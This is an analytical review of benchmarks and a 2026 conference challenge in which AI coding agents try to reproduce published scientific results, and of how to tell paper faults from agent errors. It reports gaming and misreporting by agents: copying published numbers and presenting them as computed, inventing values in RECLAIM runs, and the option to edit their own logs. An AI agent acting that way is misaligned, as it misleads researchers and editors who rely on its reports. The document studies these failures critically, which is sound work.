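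The same agent also made different choices from run to run. Across three runs on 20 papers, between 25% and 32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 of the paper's standard errors. The text did not change between runs. Ambiguous wording in a paper could explain this variation, but so could carelessness by the agent.

The abstract's wording has softened accordingly. In the April version, the root-cause analysis "reveals" that failures stem from both agents and papers. The current version replaces "reveals" with "suggests".

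### Rerunning the authors' code

Supplying the code removes most of the ambiguity, because the code contains every choice the authors made. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues supplied the code for 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks, such as reporting a coefficient or naming the group with the largest effect. The researchers ran each paper's code three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. That excluded some analyses with random steps, including one that gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38.

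They removed titles, authors' names and result files from the materials, and cut off the agents' web access. The scores below are averages over three runs.

| Measure | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 (%) | Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks correct | 93.4 | 62.1 |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0 | 35.8 |
| Tasks with no answer because the code did not run | 0.0 | 17.8 |

Codex did this badly even with extra instructions on repairing old code. With the same prompt as Claude Code, it got only 47.2% of the tasks right. It struggled with familiar problems, such as missing R packages and file paths that existed only on the authors' computers.

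Codex failed to run the code in 38.9% of Stata tasks, 25% of Python tasks and 9.6% of R tasks. Stata, a commercial program, was not installed on the test machine, so Codex had instructions to translate Stata scripts into R. The high rate for Python is more surprising, but all 49 Python tasks come from a handful of papers, so one difficult package can account for several failures. Claude Code got 100% of the Python tasks right, 94.4% of the Stata tasks and 91.9% of the R tasks.

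Wrong answers are harder to notice than failures to run. Codex also gave wrong answers on about a fifth of all the tasks and about 35% of the Python tasks. The code was known to produce the published result, so hardly any of these errors can be due to an ambiguous paper, though some may come from ambiguous questions, as on CORE-Bench.

The same two combinations of model and scaffold performed about equally well in the study by Kohler and colleagues, where the agents wrote new Python code and never had to get an old package working. The papers and prompts differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Codex struggled here more with other people's software than with statistics.

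#### Recall of published results

An agent could also score well by remembering a paper from its training data. To check this, Alizadeh and colleagues compared papers from before and after each model's training cutoff. Claude Code got 93.3% of tasks right on the earlier papers and 96.2% on the later ones, while Codex got 62.9% and 62.5%. Both Codex figures are above its overall 62.1%, so the split must leave out some tasks or weight them differently. Claude Code could work out the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers from their anonymous materials, and Codex could do so for none. Kohler and colleagues found no significant difference between five papers from before the cutoff and five from after it.

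Alizadeh and colleagues also tested both agents on the 28 social-science papers in CORE-Bench. Both solved 100% of tasks when titles and authors were visible. With these details removed, Claude Code solved 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. They take this drop as a sign that the agents had been retrieving answers instead of computing them. But Codex's rate of failing to run the code also rose from zero to 16.7%, and editing names and paths in files can break them, so recall may not fully explain the drop.

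#### Results that no one could recompute

Ten of the 221 tasks require results that cannot be produced from the materials, because the authors did not or could not share the data. One paper on cheating in surveys used a German and an American sample, but its authors released only the German one. The right answer to a question about the American sample is "No Data", which is one of the options given.

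Without the paper, both agents got all ten tasks right in every run. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the paper, Claude Code's score on these tasks dropped to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%. The agents copied the published number from the text and reported it as their own. The paper had helped them slightly on the other tasks, so a test with only reproducible results would have shown only a benefit.

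Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the paper's. Codex's score on the ten tasks fell further, to 60%. The researchers describe a similar fall for Claude Code, from 100% to 70%, but it scored 100% when it did not have the paper. With the paper and the ordinary prompt, it scored 63.3%. That is only two answers below 70% over three runs of ten tasks, so the new instruction made no clear difference to Claude Code's score.

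None of these ten cases has code that runs but gives a different number from the paper's. The benchmark tests whether an agent can admit that data are missing, which is useful but much easier than recognising that a published result is wrong.

### Testing a claim on new data

*ReplicatorBench* (2026), by Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, is the only one of the three studies with a real mix of claims that held up and claims that failed when people tested them. Its 39 claims come from SCORE, a large American project in which teams of researchers wrote down their criteria in advance and then tested published claims on new data. By the benchmark's count, 20 claims met the criteria and 19 did not. Because the data are new, a failed claim may still hold for the original sample.

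The agent has to extract the details of the study, find suitable new data on the web, plan the analysis, run it and reach a verdict. Nguyen and colleagues divide this work into 3,128 checkpoints. Scores are percentages, and GPT-4o judges the extraction, planning, execution and interpretation stages.

| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extracting the details | 57.6 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 63.7 |
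| Finding at least one right data source | 57.9 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| Finding every source needed | 10.5 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Planning the analysis | 77.5 | 69.2 | 83.8 | 79.4 |
| Running it | 80.5 | 69.1 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| Interpreting the output | 82.3 | 87.0 | 94.5 | 91.3 |
| Same verdict as the human team | 61.5 | 48.7 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

Finding the data was by far the weakest stage. GPT-5 found everything needed for only three of the 19 claims this stage applied to. The grading was lenient, since the home page of the US Census Bureau's data site counted as a match for a particular table on the site. On average, only about 7% of the links GPT-5 returned for a claim were right. Newer models would probably search better.

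These failures did not affect the verdicts, because the agents then received the data that the human teams had used. In real use, an agent would analyse whatever data it had found. A test on an unsuitable sample could then produce a null result even if the statistics contained no errors, and how often that would happen was not measured here.

Even with the right folder, an agent can use the wrong data. In one run, the agent translated an R script into Python, and the translation crashed because it never loaded the dataset. The agent added a line to load a file called "data_clean", but the original script used "data_clean_5pct", a name the agent had read 16 turns earlier. Both files existed, so the program ran without an error and the agent reached the wrong conclusion. An observer could detect the substitution only by comparing the two scripts.

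Nguyen and colleagues warn that translating code into Python can introduce such errors while making the code easier to run. Still, with o3, GPT-4o and GPT-5, the agent's verdicts matched the human teams' more often when it translated the code than when it ran the original. GPT-5 did worse when it had no code and had to write the analysis from the paper.

#### Telling sound claims from unsound ones

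GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 30 of the 39 claims. Answering "criteria met" every time would have matched on 20, and GPT-5-mini matched on only 19. GPT-5 did better than the agents in *REPRO-Bench* (2025), but the tasks differ, and a yes-or-no verdict is easier to guess. *REPRO-Bench* had agents rate the reproducibility of social-science papers on a four-point scale. The best existing agent chose the right level 21.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and one built for the task reached 36.6%.

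The interpretation scores are too favourable. GPT-5 scored 91.3 for interpreting the output, yet got nearly a quarter of the verdicts wrong. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-5's own score fell to 77.4, and o3's fell from 94.5 to 72.1.

Nguyen and colleagues do not report agents' results separately for claims that held and claims that did not. Their averages for GPT-5 fit only 14 correct verdicts out of 21 for one kind of claim and 16 out of 18 for the other, and these totals differ slightly from the 20 and 19 claims they state. It is unclear which kind is which, so GPT-5 failed to confirm either seven claims that people had replicated or only two. An editor would need to know which to decide whether to trust its negative verdicts.

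### What separates a gap in the paper from a mistake by the agent

An ambiguous paper leads to a wrong number only when the agent guesses its meaning wrongly, so one failed run from the text alone can't show how much of the fault is the paper's and how much is the agent's. The three studies suggest an order in which to look for the fault.

The first step is to give the same agent the original code and data. If it still misses the published number, the paper's wording is not the cause, and the likely causes are the environment, the agent or the code itself. If it now matches, the cause is the paper's text, the agent's reading of it, or both. None of the three studies compared every agent on every paper with and without the code. Nguyen and colleagues came closest with GPT-5, but they used new data, so the published number was no longer the target.

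The next step is to find the first choice on which the two scripts differ, then ask people who have not seen the authors' code whether the paper's text specifies that choice. Kohler and colleagues successfully automated the search for the difference, but their judges and annotators disagreed on whether the text specified the choice. Knowing what the authors chose may make a vague sentence look clearer than it is.

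There isn't yet enough evidence to blame the paper for most of the failures. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) sorts 420 claims from 20 papers that an automated system could not reproduce. Data problems account for 251 of them, including 212 for which the data were unavailable. Insufficiently specified analyses account for 47, and agent errors for 48. Kohler and colleagues had selected papers with usable data, which removes much of the largest category and makes the other two look more important.

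If the authors have not released their code, neither step is possible. An agent can still change one unstated choice at a time, keep the rest of the analysis fixed, and see whether any reasonable reading gives the published number. An agent that tries enough readings may match a single coefficient by luck, which is the danger Alizadeh and colleagues created with their prompt. It is much less likely to match a hundred coefficients that way, so a reading that reproduces a whole set of tables is probably the one the authors used.

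## Several attempts on the same paper: the ICML 2026 challenge and repeated runs

When one agent misses a published number, having other agents try the same paper can help check the result. The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge did this on a large scale between 15 July and 2 August 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, organised it with AlphaXiv, a website for discussing papers. Participants had their own coding agents try to reproduce papers from that year's conference, then published the results. Nobody had established beforehand which claims were true, so a verdict of "falsified" could mean that the paper was wrong or that the agent had made a mistake.

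### How the challenge worked

The organisers supplied a list of claims extracted from each paper. The agent tested them one by one and published a logbook, a public website with a page for each claim. Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required an attempt even if the authors had released no code or data. A recording tool saved each command with its output and running time.

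An LLM judge then gave each claim a verdict. Under Hugging Face's (2026) scoring rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points. A "toy" reproduction, done at a much smaller scale than the original, earned one point, and anything else earned nothing. Agents had to label toy tests and explain what had prevented a full-scale test.

Verification and falsification earned the same points, so agents had no reason to side with the paper. But the rules listed no points for a toy falsification, so an agent with a negative result from a small test could score only if the judge accepted it as a full falsification.

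The rules also let participants replace a paper's language model with a comparable open model and still get full credit, as long as the model was not the paper's own contribution and they documented the swap. This kept costs down, but a negative result could then simply mean that the finding does not carry over to the other model.

Participants had to publish full run logs only to compete for either of two special awards, one of which was for the best falsification. In other logbooks, a reader might see the commands that produced a result but not what else the agent had tried.

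### What the totals mean

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) is the organisers' account of the challenge. According to a summary by Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers were fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242.

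The summary also gives a total of 35,908 extracted claims, or 16 per paper. The leading participants' logbooks covered only about five claims each, so the total may count the same claim once for each logbook that tested it.

The number of papers with at least one claim marked "falsified" rises with the number of tests even when the papers are sound, so the 23% is not an estimate of how many papers are wrong. Suppose each paper had five claims, all true, and three teams tested every claim. If each test had an independent 2% chance of wrongly ending in "falsified", about 26% of the papers would have at least one claim marked that way. Real errors would cluster more than this, which would lower the figure.

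Many of the negative verdicts conflicted with a positive one. If "contested" covers the 242 papers with conflicting results, they make up nearly half of the roughly 510 papers in the 23%. The rest may include papers that only one team tried to reproduce.

An unnamed Hugging Face user recounted the leaderboard in a reply to ProCreations, the participant who came second:

| | ai-sherpa (first) | ProCreations (second) |
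|---|---:|---:|
| Logbooks | 363 | 352 |
| Claims verified | 1,770 | 1,614 |
| Claims falsified | 160 | 267 |
| Toy reproductions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 8 | 18 |
| Points | 3,863 | 3,805 |

Each of these participants averaged more than 18 logbooks a day, which left little time for a person to check the agents' work. ProCreations falsified 14% of the claims and ai-sherpa 8%, though they did not necessarily test the same papers.

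Of ProCreations's 267 falsified claims, 142 appeared with exactly the same wording and a "verified" verdict in someone else's logbook. Across the whole challenge, the recount found 405 claims with both verdicts in 240 papers, close to Abid's count of 242. The same model, GLM-5.2, judged all the logbooks, so a change of judge can't explain the conflicts.

People can easily treat a low success rate as a judgement on the papers, as another review of the same conference shows. SAI, a venture co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined the 168 papers chosen for oral presentation. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions. Only 34 recovered more than 40% of a paper's claims, and eight recovered more than 80%. Huxiu, which republished the article, summarised this as over 90% of top papers failing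 verification.

The causes of failure included missing files, broken dependencies and public models that were no longer online, as well as results that did not match. The median cost of fully reproducing a paper would be about $8,900, and 17 of the papers would cost over $100,000 each, so some of the claims may have been too expensive to test. Readers therefore can't infer from the eight successes how many of the other 97 papers contain a false result.

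### One corollary, two verdicts

The reply to ProCreations describes in detail one of the 405 conflicts, which concerns Corollary 5.6 of a theoretical paper. The corollary is about a "balanced" solution that depends on a parameter α and on the width of a network. Its range for α includes the endpoint 2/3.

ProCreations's agent tested the endpoint at 60 widths. The relevant curvature was negative at every width, which made the balanced point a local maximum and contradicted the corollary. The judge marked the claim as falsified. Another participant, AceVikings, tested α at 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, with three widths, and got results that matched the corollary. A further test at 0.66 failed, but this was attributed in the logbook to slow convergence near the boundary. The judge marked the claim as verified.

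Each verdict fits the evidence in its own logbook, and according to the reply, the judge was instructed to decide on that basis. The two agents had tested different parts of the claim. A statement about a whole range is false if it fails at even one point, so if ProCreations's calculation is right, the corollary is wrong as written, despite the four successes elsewhere in the range.

The extent of the error is less clear. The authors might only need to exclude the endpoint. But if the curvature varies smoothly with α, a clearly negative value at 2/3 implies negative values just below it too, and the failure at 0.66 could be the same problem. Calculating the curvature at 0.66 would settle this, unlike more runs at 0.25.

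### Falsifications that held up and ones that did not

Some of the faults agents found were real. Abid's confirmed cases include a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose theory and code used different loss functions (the quantities that training minimises). In another case, padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long, distorted the evaluation. The organisers contacted authors, some of whom confirmed the findings and began corrections.

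The mismatched loss function could lead two careful agents to different results. An agent that reruns the authors' code may get the published number, while one that rebuilds the experiment from the equations may not. Neither would have made a mistake, and comparing their scripts would reveal the fault in the paper.

Some claims failed only after a long time, so short experiments missed the counterexamples and made false claims look true. The truncated runs described so far mostly had the opposite effect, making sound results look wrong.

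Further review also disproved some of the claimed falsifications. The summary gives no count of those disproved or those confirmed, so the share that an expert would confirm is unknown. Abid argues in the post that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions, interpret long-run behaviour and judge qualitative results.

#### Negative results at reduced scale

One participant's collection on Hugging Face includes the verdict that an "18% zero-shot R@1 claim does not reproduce at reduced scale". The paper is about working out where a photograph was taken by matching it to images from another viewpoint. R@1 is the share of searches in which the first match is correct, and "zero-shot" means the system was not trained on the data used for the test.

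A system trained on less data or for less time would usually find fewer correct matches, so we would expect a low score whether or not the claim is true. A more informative test would compare the paper's method with an older one, both trained at the same reduced scale. Even if the new method had no advantage at that scale, it might still have one at full scale. The verdict includes the scale of the test, but a reader who repeats only "does not reproduce" is making a much stronger claim.

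ProCreations published a similar logbook on a paper about momentum, a technique in which each training step carries over part of the previous one. The paper examines how momentum affects the sharpness, or curvature, of the solutions that training reaches. The agent worked from the paper's equations, printed settings and figures, without running the authors' training scripts. It reported three of the six claims as verified and three as falsified "in the reduced exact-measurement scope".

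The results line also includes "12/12 expected". Six claims at two points each make 12, so the agent apparently expected full marks on every claim, including the three reduced-scope falsifications. Reduced-scope calculations can expose an inconsistency between a formula and a figure, but they are much weaker evidence against a claim about what happens when someone trains a network.

#### Verdicts that barely test the finding

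A correct falsification may have nothing to do with the paper's result. In *Reproducibility logbook*, ProCreations marked a claim about a reinforcement-learning method as false because the formula in the challenge's list differed from the paper's main theorem. If the list had the formula wrong, the error was in extracting the claim, like the errors Kohler and colleagues traced to their descriptions of papers, and the theorem could still be correct.

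In *Falsification logbook* (ProCreations), the agent rejected all six claims from a paper on relational reasoning by language models, using only arithmetic on the paper's tables and without querying any model. One claim was that performance drops by 45% as the problems become more complex, but the tables gave a drop of 26 percentage points, or 35% in relative terms. If the agent copied the figures correctly, the claimed size of the drop is wrong. Performance still fell a lot as complexity increased, so "falsified" here applies only to the size of the drop.

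Positive verdicts can rest on equally little evidence. For ProCreations, in *Claim 6*, the agent verified a threshold by evaluating the paper's equation for it, and stated that it had not rerun the underlying optimisation. That was a fair test of the claim as worded, which was about what the authors had derived, but it did not show that the optimisation behaves as the equation predicts.

Another participant's work shows why toy labels matter. For a paper about detecting deception in models trained by reinforcement learning, JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, reported a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 got two of five mathematics problems right. JIghomena claimed one point each for two toy reproductions in that logbook. In another logbook, JIghomena defended a general test of whether a model solves more problems when it gets several tries, calling it a "faithful" stand-in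 for claims about accuracy and reasoning. These tests replaced the papers' experiments altogether, so neither a good nor a bad score would have been much evidence about the papers.

### Twelve runs with a completion gate

The challenge had many attempts but little control over how agents made them. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes a smaller, more controlled experiment, with three independent runs on each of four papers under the same conditions. The four papers cover ways of combining machine learning with physical equations, including methods that recover an equation from measurements. Agents got the papers' source text and data but were not allowed to use the authors' code.

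Hans and Bilionis built their procedure around a completion gate, a set of checks that the work must pass before it counts as finished. The agent first lists the paper's computational claims as targets and then works on one target at a time. To mark a target as matched, it needs all of the following:

- a recorded run that produced the output;
- a record linking the output to the code, settings, random seed and relevant passages of the paper;
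- a comparison with the published result, under an acceptance rule written down before the comparison;
- a place for the result in the final report.

A program outside the agent checks these records and compares digital fingerprints of files to catch any figure copied directly from the paper. The work passes this gate only when every target is matched and the report exists. If the agent stops early, a queue of ten prepared prompts tells it to reopen the work, check what is missing and carry on.

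The gate goes further than the PaperBench scaffold that only took away the agent's option to stop. It gives the agent a list of unfinished work and requires evidence for each item. The saved records should also help the agent stay coherent, as AiScientist's shared files seemed to.

All 12 runs passed the gate and matched 158 targets in total, about 13 per run. Because every run used the gate, the experiment can't show how many would have finished without it.

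#### How the completed runs differed

Runs on the same paper differed in how they divided it into targets, how close they came to the published numbers, how long they took, and how many intermediate runs they replaced before accepting a result. They also used different rules for what counted as a match. Two runs could both be complete even though one had used a looser rule or treated several results as a single target.

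To compare the runs, Hans and Bilionis grouped targets that concerned the same claim and applied one threshold to all of them, regardless of the rule the agent had chosen. For a paper about recovering equations from data, they allowed the recovered coefficients to be off by 10%. The paper had reported errors below 5% on clean data, so a run could be less accurate than the original and still pass. They describe the 10% threshold as a convention of their analysis.

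The result of 158 matches out of 158 depends on choices the agents made. The agents wrote their own lists of targets and acceptance rules. The program could check that the records were complete and consistent, but not that the rules were strict enough. Hans and Bilionis acknowledge that an accepted target may omit part of the paper's claim, and that passing the checks does not prove that the agent's method is the only one consistent with the text.

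The gate would also be awkward to use on a paper that is wrong. An agent may document that a result did not reproduce, but the gate still counts the work as incomplete and keeps prompting the agent to continue until it matches every target. Some agents would persist and find their own mistake, while others might try another seed or define the claim more loosely. Writing the acceptance rule in advance limits this, but an agent could still write a lenient rule. A gate meant for testing doubtful papers would need to accept a well-supported negative result as finished work.

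Three of the four papers date from 2016 and 2017 and describe widely used methods, so implementations of them were probably in the models' training data. The success rate may be lower on new or obscure papers.

### When agents agree

Suppose an agent wrongly fails on 30% of sound papers. If its failures were independent, it would fail three times in a row on fewer than 3% of them, so three failures would strongly suggest a problem with the paper. If it instead failed on the same 30% every time, the second and third attempts would add no information.

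The early results on CORE-Bench lie between these extremes. The GPT-4o agent passed 21% of its attempts at the Hard tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have failed all three attempts on about 49% of the tasks, but it did so on 69%. The repeated failures occurred mostly because some tasks were hard for this agent, and partly because of faults in the benchmark.

Using different models should help, but different models can still make the same mistake. *FIRE-Bench* reports that all the agents skipped the same step in its task about race and medical predictions, although they ran on three different models. Models learn from much of the same public text and tend to fall back on the same defaults. They also read the same paper, so a missing detail can mislead all of them.

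In the challenge, participants chose their own agents, so several logbooks on a paper could come from the same model. Three falsifications from that model might then be closer to one independent attempt than to three. Agents could also read earlier logbooks on the same paper, since these were public. GLM-5.2 judged everything, so if it misunderstood a claim, that could affect every logbook that tested the claim.

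Agreement on a success is usually more informative than agreement on a failure, because a wrong procedure rarely produces the right number by chance. But this holds only if the agents did not know the published number. The challenge gave them the full paper, so each could adjust its settings until the result matched. Several matches obtained that way would show that some reasonable-looking settings give the published value, but not necessarily that the authors' settings do.

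How many agents support or dispute a mathematical claim hardly matters. Anyone can recalculate the curvature at α = 2/3, and one correct counterexample outweighs any number of successful tests elsewhere. Experimental claims can rarely be checked so quickly. A second failure to reproduce one is stronger evidence if it comes from a different model using newly written code at the paper's full scale, and if the same set-up has first reproduced a result already known to be sound.

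## Which failures can pass for a genuine non-replication

A failed attempt can look like evidence against the paper or like an ordinary crash, depending on what the observer can check. An editor may see only the verdict. A reviewer may also have the run log, and a researcher with the data and enough computing time can rerun the experiment. The table lists what each would find.

| What happened | Verdict only | Verdict and run log | Able to rerun |
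|---|---|---|---|
| Environment failure | "Not reproduced", if crashes have no verdict of their own | Error messages and no result | The result, once the software works |
| Truncated run | "Not reproduced" | Fewer steps, samples or seeds than in the paper | Whether the gap closes at full scale |
| Substitution | "Not reproduced", sometimes "reproduced" | A file or model that differs from the paper's | Whether the right one gives the published number |
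| Misread method | "Not reproduced", sometimes "reproduced" | Code that departs from the paper, visible mainly to someone who knows the field | Whether corrected code gives the published number |
| Loss of coherence | "Not reproduced" | An earlier discovery that the final run ignores | Whether acting on the discovery changes the result |
| Faithful run outside tolerance | "Not reproduced" or "partial" | No visible mistake | How much the result varies between seeds and machines |
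| Copied or invented number | Usually "reproduced" | No command that produced the number | The number the experiment really gives |

### Crashes counted as misses

A crash misleads people only when someone counts it as "not reproduced", which scoring schemes make easy. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a system that gives researchers feedback on unfinished papers, partly by trying to reproduce their experiments. In a test on 40 papers, 47% of its reproduction plans ran no commands, usually because the repository didn't contain enough information. Of the plans that did run, 34.5% ended in "error", a label that covers both crashes and numbers that don't match, so readers can't tell from the totals how many of those errors contradict a paper.

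RECLAIM has a similar problem. Its judge scores each run from 0 to 10, and scores from 2 to 5 generally become "not reproduced". A 2 can mean that the code failed before the experiment started, while a 5 means that the agent honestly ran a full evaluation and got a different result. Runs that follow the right pipeline but miss the target usually score 6 or 7 and are labelled "partial". Someone who searched the "not reproduced" verdicts for doubtful papers would find many crashes and miss many of the best candidates.

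Refusals can also pass for genuine non-replications. Kirgis and colleagues note that benchmarks count it as a failure when a model declines a task or stops responding without explanation.

A crash is easy to recognise from the run log unless the agent found a way to carry on, as happened with the Java package on CORE-Bench. Some environment failures also produce no error message when they do the damage. In one RECLAIM run on a robot-learning paper, two incompatible simulation packages silently corrupted the training data while converting it. The agent trained on the corrupted data and discovered the problem only in round 233 of a possible 300. If it had stopped earlier, it could have reported a poor success rate from a program that had apparently worked.

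### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Truncated runs, substitutions and misread methods are more misleading, because each can leave a real measurement from the wrong experiment.

A truncated run is usually the easiest of these to spot, because the log contains the number of steps or samples. In RECLAIM, the agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of four models that Salunkhe and colleagues compared, tested a method for training language models made of many specialised parts, which was supposed to beat a baseline. The agent's own timeout stopped the baseline after 205 training steps. The agent then reported that the result did not reproduce, although it had 61% of its computing budget left. Stopping the baseline early tends to make the new method look better, and stopping the new method early tends to make it look worse, so a reader who checks the length of only one run may misjudge the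 result.

Substitutions can happen even when the agent picks the right database. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* uses papers based on SEER, a large American cancer registry. SEER dropped Detroit from its April 2022 release, so an agent that downloads current data may get a different population from the one in an older paper. Of the 420 claims that the study's system failed to reproduce, 39 had data-related explanations such as revised records or changed population counts. A reader of the log would see the expected database and a sensible analysis, and would suspect the data only if they knew the registry's history.

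In the same work, a change of method changed a paper's result. The paper found that deaths from bone cancer had not fallen significantly since the 1990s, after adjusting for other factors. To test this finding's robustness, an agent selected patients by the location of the tumour instead of by the registry's category for bone cancer. This added 3,974 records, and the fall in deaths became significant. A co-author with medical expertise judged the new selection probably less defensible, because it changed which diseases were in the sample.

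Here the agent changed the definition on purpose, and the original analysis was available for comparison. An agent that made the same change by accident would have submitted a significant result that contradicted the paper. Its code would have run correctly, and a reader would need to know how the registry classifies tumours to see what had gone wrong.

An agent can also run the wrong procedure by following the authors' code exactly. One RECLAIM paper presents a method for predicting links in networks that change over time, with a setting called γ at 0.9. The released training script doesn't pass that value to the program, which uses 0.5 without warning. Muse Spark 1.2, another of the four models, fixed this and averaged 98.90 over five seeds, compared with 98.89 in the paper. An agent that ran the script as released would have logged the authors' own commands, with no visible deviation.

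When an agent loses coherence, the log often contains plenty of evidence, but the reader has to connect passages that may be hundreds of steps apart, as with the forgotten label correction in the bird example.

### When the log shows no mistake

When a faithful run lands outside the tolerance, a reader can't tell why from the log alone. The log would look much the same if the published number were wrong, if the agent had drawn an unlucky seed, or if the authors' hardware had given slightly different results. Salunkhe and colleagues decided against having people reproduce every paper because of the work involved and the difficulty of confirming the intended procedure with each paper's authors.

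Rerunning the experiment shows how much the result varies. If the published number falls within that range, the variation can explain most of the difference. If every rerun misses by a similar amount, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be a setting that the paper doesn't state and that every rerun gets wrong in the same way.

Logs can also be incomplete or altered. RECLAIM's agents have permission to edit the files that record their commands, and no check would detect an edit. The logs of Muse Spark 1.2 contain one line per round instead of its reasoning, so a reader can see what it did but often has to guess why. An agent's stated confidence does not make up for the missing information, since on CORE-Bench it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

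### How RECLAIM's failures divide

RECLAIM gives a rough idea of how common each kind of evidence is. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2 each attempted 100 papers once. Of the 400 attempts, the judge confirmed 73 as reproductions, leaving 327 failures. Of these, 28 have no failure-type label. The other 299 divide as follows.

| What the run leaves behind | Labels and number of runs | Total | Share |
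|---|---|---:|---:|
| No number | Failed before any number (31), build and dependency failures (24), never launched an experiment (13) | 68 | 23% |
| A number that could mislead | Ran but landed outside tolerance (76), rebuilt the method without checking it (63), wrong experiment (46), wrong artifact, such as a different model or dataset (37) | 222 | 74% |
| A faked match | Reported a number from the authors' files (9) | 9 | 3% |

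The original count of 38 runs with wrong artifacts includes one that the judge accepted as a reproduction. The middle group would make up 68% of all 327 failures if none of the 28 unlabelled runs left a misleading number, and 76% if all of them did.

About three-quarters of the failures could therefore produce a number that someone might cite as evidence against the paper. Of these, only the 76 runs whose results fell outside tolerance appear to have tested the right thing with a sound procedure. Another 83 ran the wrong experiment or used the wrong artifact, and the remaining 63 relied on new code that nobody had checked against any figure in the paper.

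DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent, failed least often, but its failures were the most likely to produce a number. Of its 60 labelled failures, 54 are in the middle group. For Qwen3.6-27B, 47 of 77 are, because it often failed before measuring anything. A better agent may therefore fail less often, but in ways that are harder to dismiss. *FIRE-Bench* reports a similar pattern, in which the stronger agents contradicted the paper more often.

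Several of these placements are debatable. The label for build failures means that the run produced no *valid* number, so some of those 24 runs may have produced an invalid one. Not every run in the middle group missed the published number, either. In one "wrong experiment", DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated an object-detection model and got 46.3, exactly the published score. Many people would call that a successful rerun, but the judge rejected it because the task called for a particular training run and the agent had used the authors' trained model.

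The 76 faithful misses are also not all clear non-replications, because they include the run whose baseline stopped after 205 steps. A language model assigned the failure labels. Salunkhe and colleagues had people check the judge's scores but report no such check of these labels.

The nine faked matches are probably an undercount. The judge found serious integrity problems in 53 runs, including invented values, numbers copied from the paper and measurements on the wrong data. Each run has only one label, so a run with an invented value may appear under "wrong experiment" or in another row.

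### How much one miss should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a miss should lower confidence in a published result. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that the result holds. If it does not hold, the agent fails to match the published number 95% of the time and matches it by luck in the other 5%. If the result does hold, the agent still misses it with probability *m*. After one miss, the probability that the result holds is

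0.8*m* / (0.8*m* + 0.2 × 0.95)

The numerator is the chance that the result is true and the agent misses it, and the denominator is the total chance of a miss. At *m* = 5%, for example, the fraction is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 0.17.

| Miss rate on true results (*m*) | Where a similar rate occurs | Probability that the result holds after a miss |
|---:|---|---:|
| 5% | Top agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, with code known to work | 0.17 |
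| 36.5% | Raff's attempts to rebuild 255 papers | 0.61 |
| 59% | RECLAIM's best agent when authors released code, data and trained models | 0.71 |
| 85% | RECLAIM's best agent when authors released no code | 0.78 |

A failed reproduction would make a probably true result look probably false if the agent almost never fails, but it is very weak evidence if the agent usually fails.

The RECLAIM figures, like Raff's, are overall miss rates, so they may include papers whose results do not hold. The miss rate on true results would then be lower. If a fifth of RECLAIM's papers were wrong, as in this example, the two values of *m* would fall from 59% to 50% and from 85% to 82.5%. This correction would change the final probabilities only slightly, to 0.68 and 0.78.

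The 5% rate is also hard to apply to an ordinary paper. When Nadgir and colleagues gave a top CORE-Bench agent 20 papers, not all of which they had verified, it missed 28% of the time even with a person helping. At that rate, one miss lowers the probability to 0.54.

An observer who reads the log can set aside misses that have little to do with the paper. A crash is about as likely whether or not the paper's result is true, so it leaves the probability of a true result at 0.80. In RECLAIM, discarding every run that crashed or went visibly wrong leaves 72 labelled reproductions and 76 faithful misses, a miss rate of 51%. At that rate, one faithful miss would lower the probability to about 0.68. An observer without the log has to use the overall miss rate of 82%, so a miss lowers the probability only to 0.77.

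This calculation assumes that agents crash or go astray equally often on true and false results. Even so, a miss with no visible mistake is fairly weak evidence when half of all apparently faithful runs miss. The observer needs to show that this attempt would probably have succeeded if the result were true. If further checks brought *m* down to 10%, a miss would lower the probability to 0.30.

### Checks that separate the cases

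One of the easiest checks is to match an intermediate value from the paper before looking at the target. In one RECLAIM run, MiniMax-M2.7 rebuilt a method for classifying images when some categories have very few examples. The paper reports 61.4% accuracy for an ordinary baseline and 65.9% for the full method. The agent's baseline reached only 54.2%, and its version of the method reached 40.8%. Since the baseline was already seven points short, the agent had good reason to suspect its data, training or scoring before the new method, but it carried on building.

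This check catches environment failures, substitutions and misreadings that affect the stages before the new method. It does not catch mistakes in the method itself, so an agent could match the baseline and still get that part wrong. A short trial run is a poor replacement for this check, because a program that runs on a small sample may still compute the wrong thing. Agents did trial runs in 148 of the 299 labelled failures (49%), compared with 45 of RECLAIM's 73 successful runs (62%).

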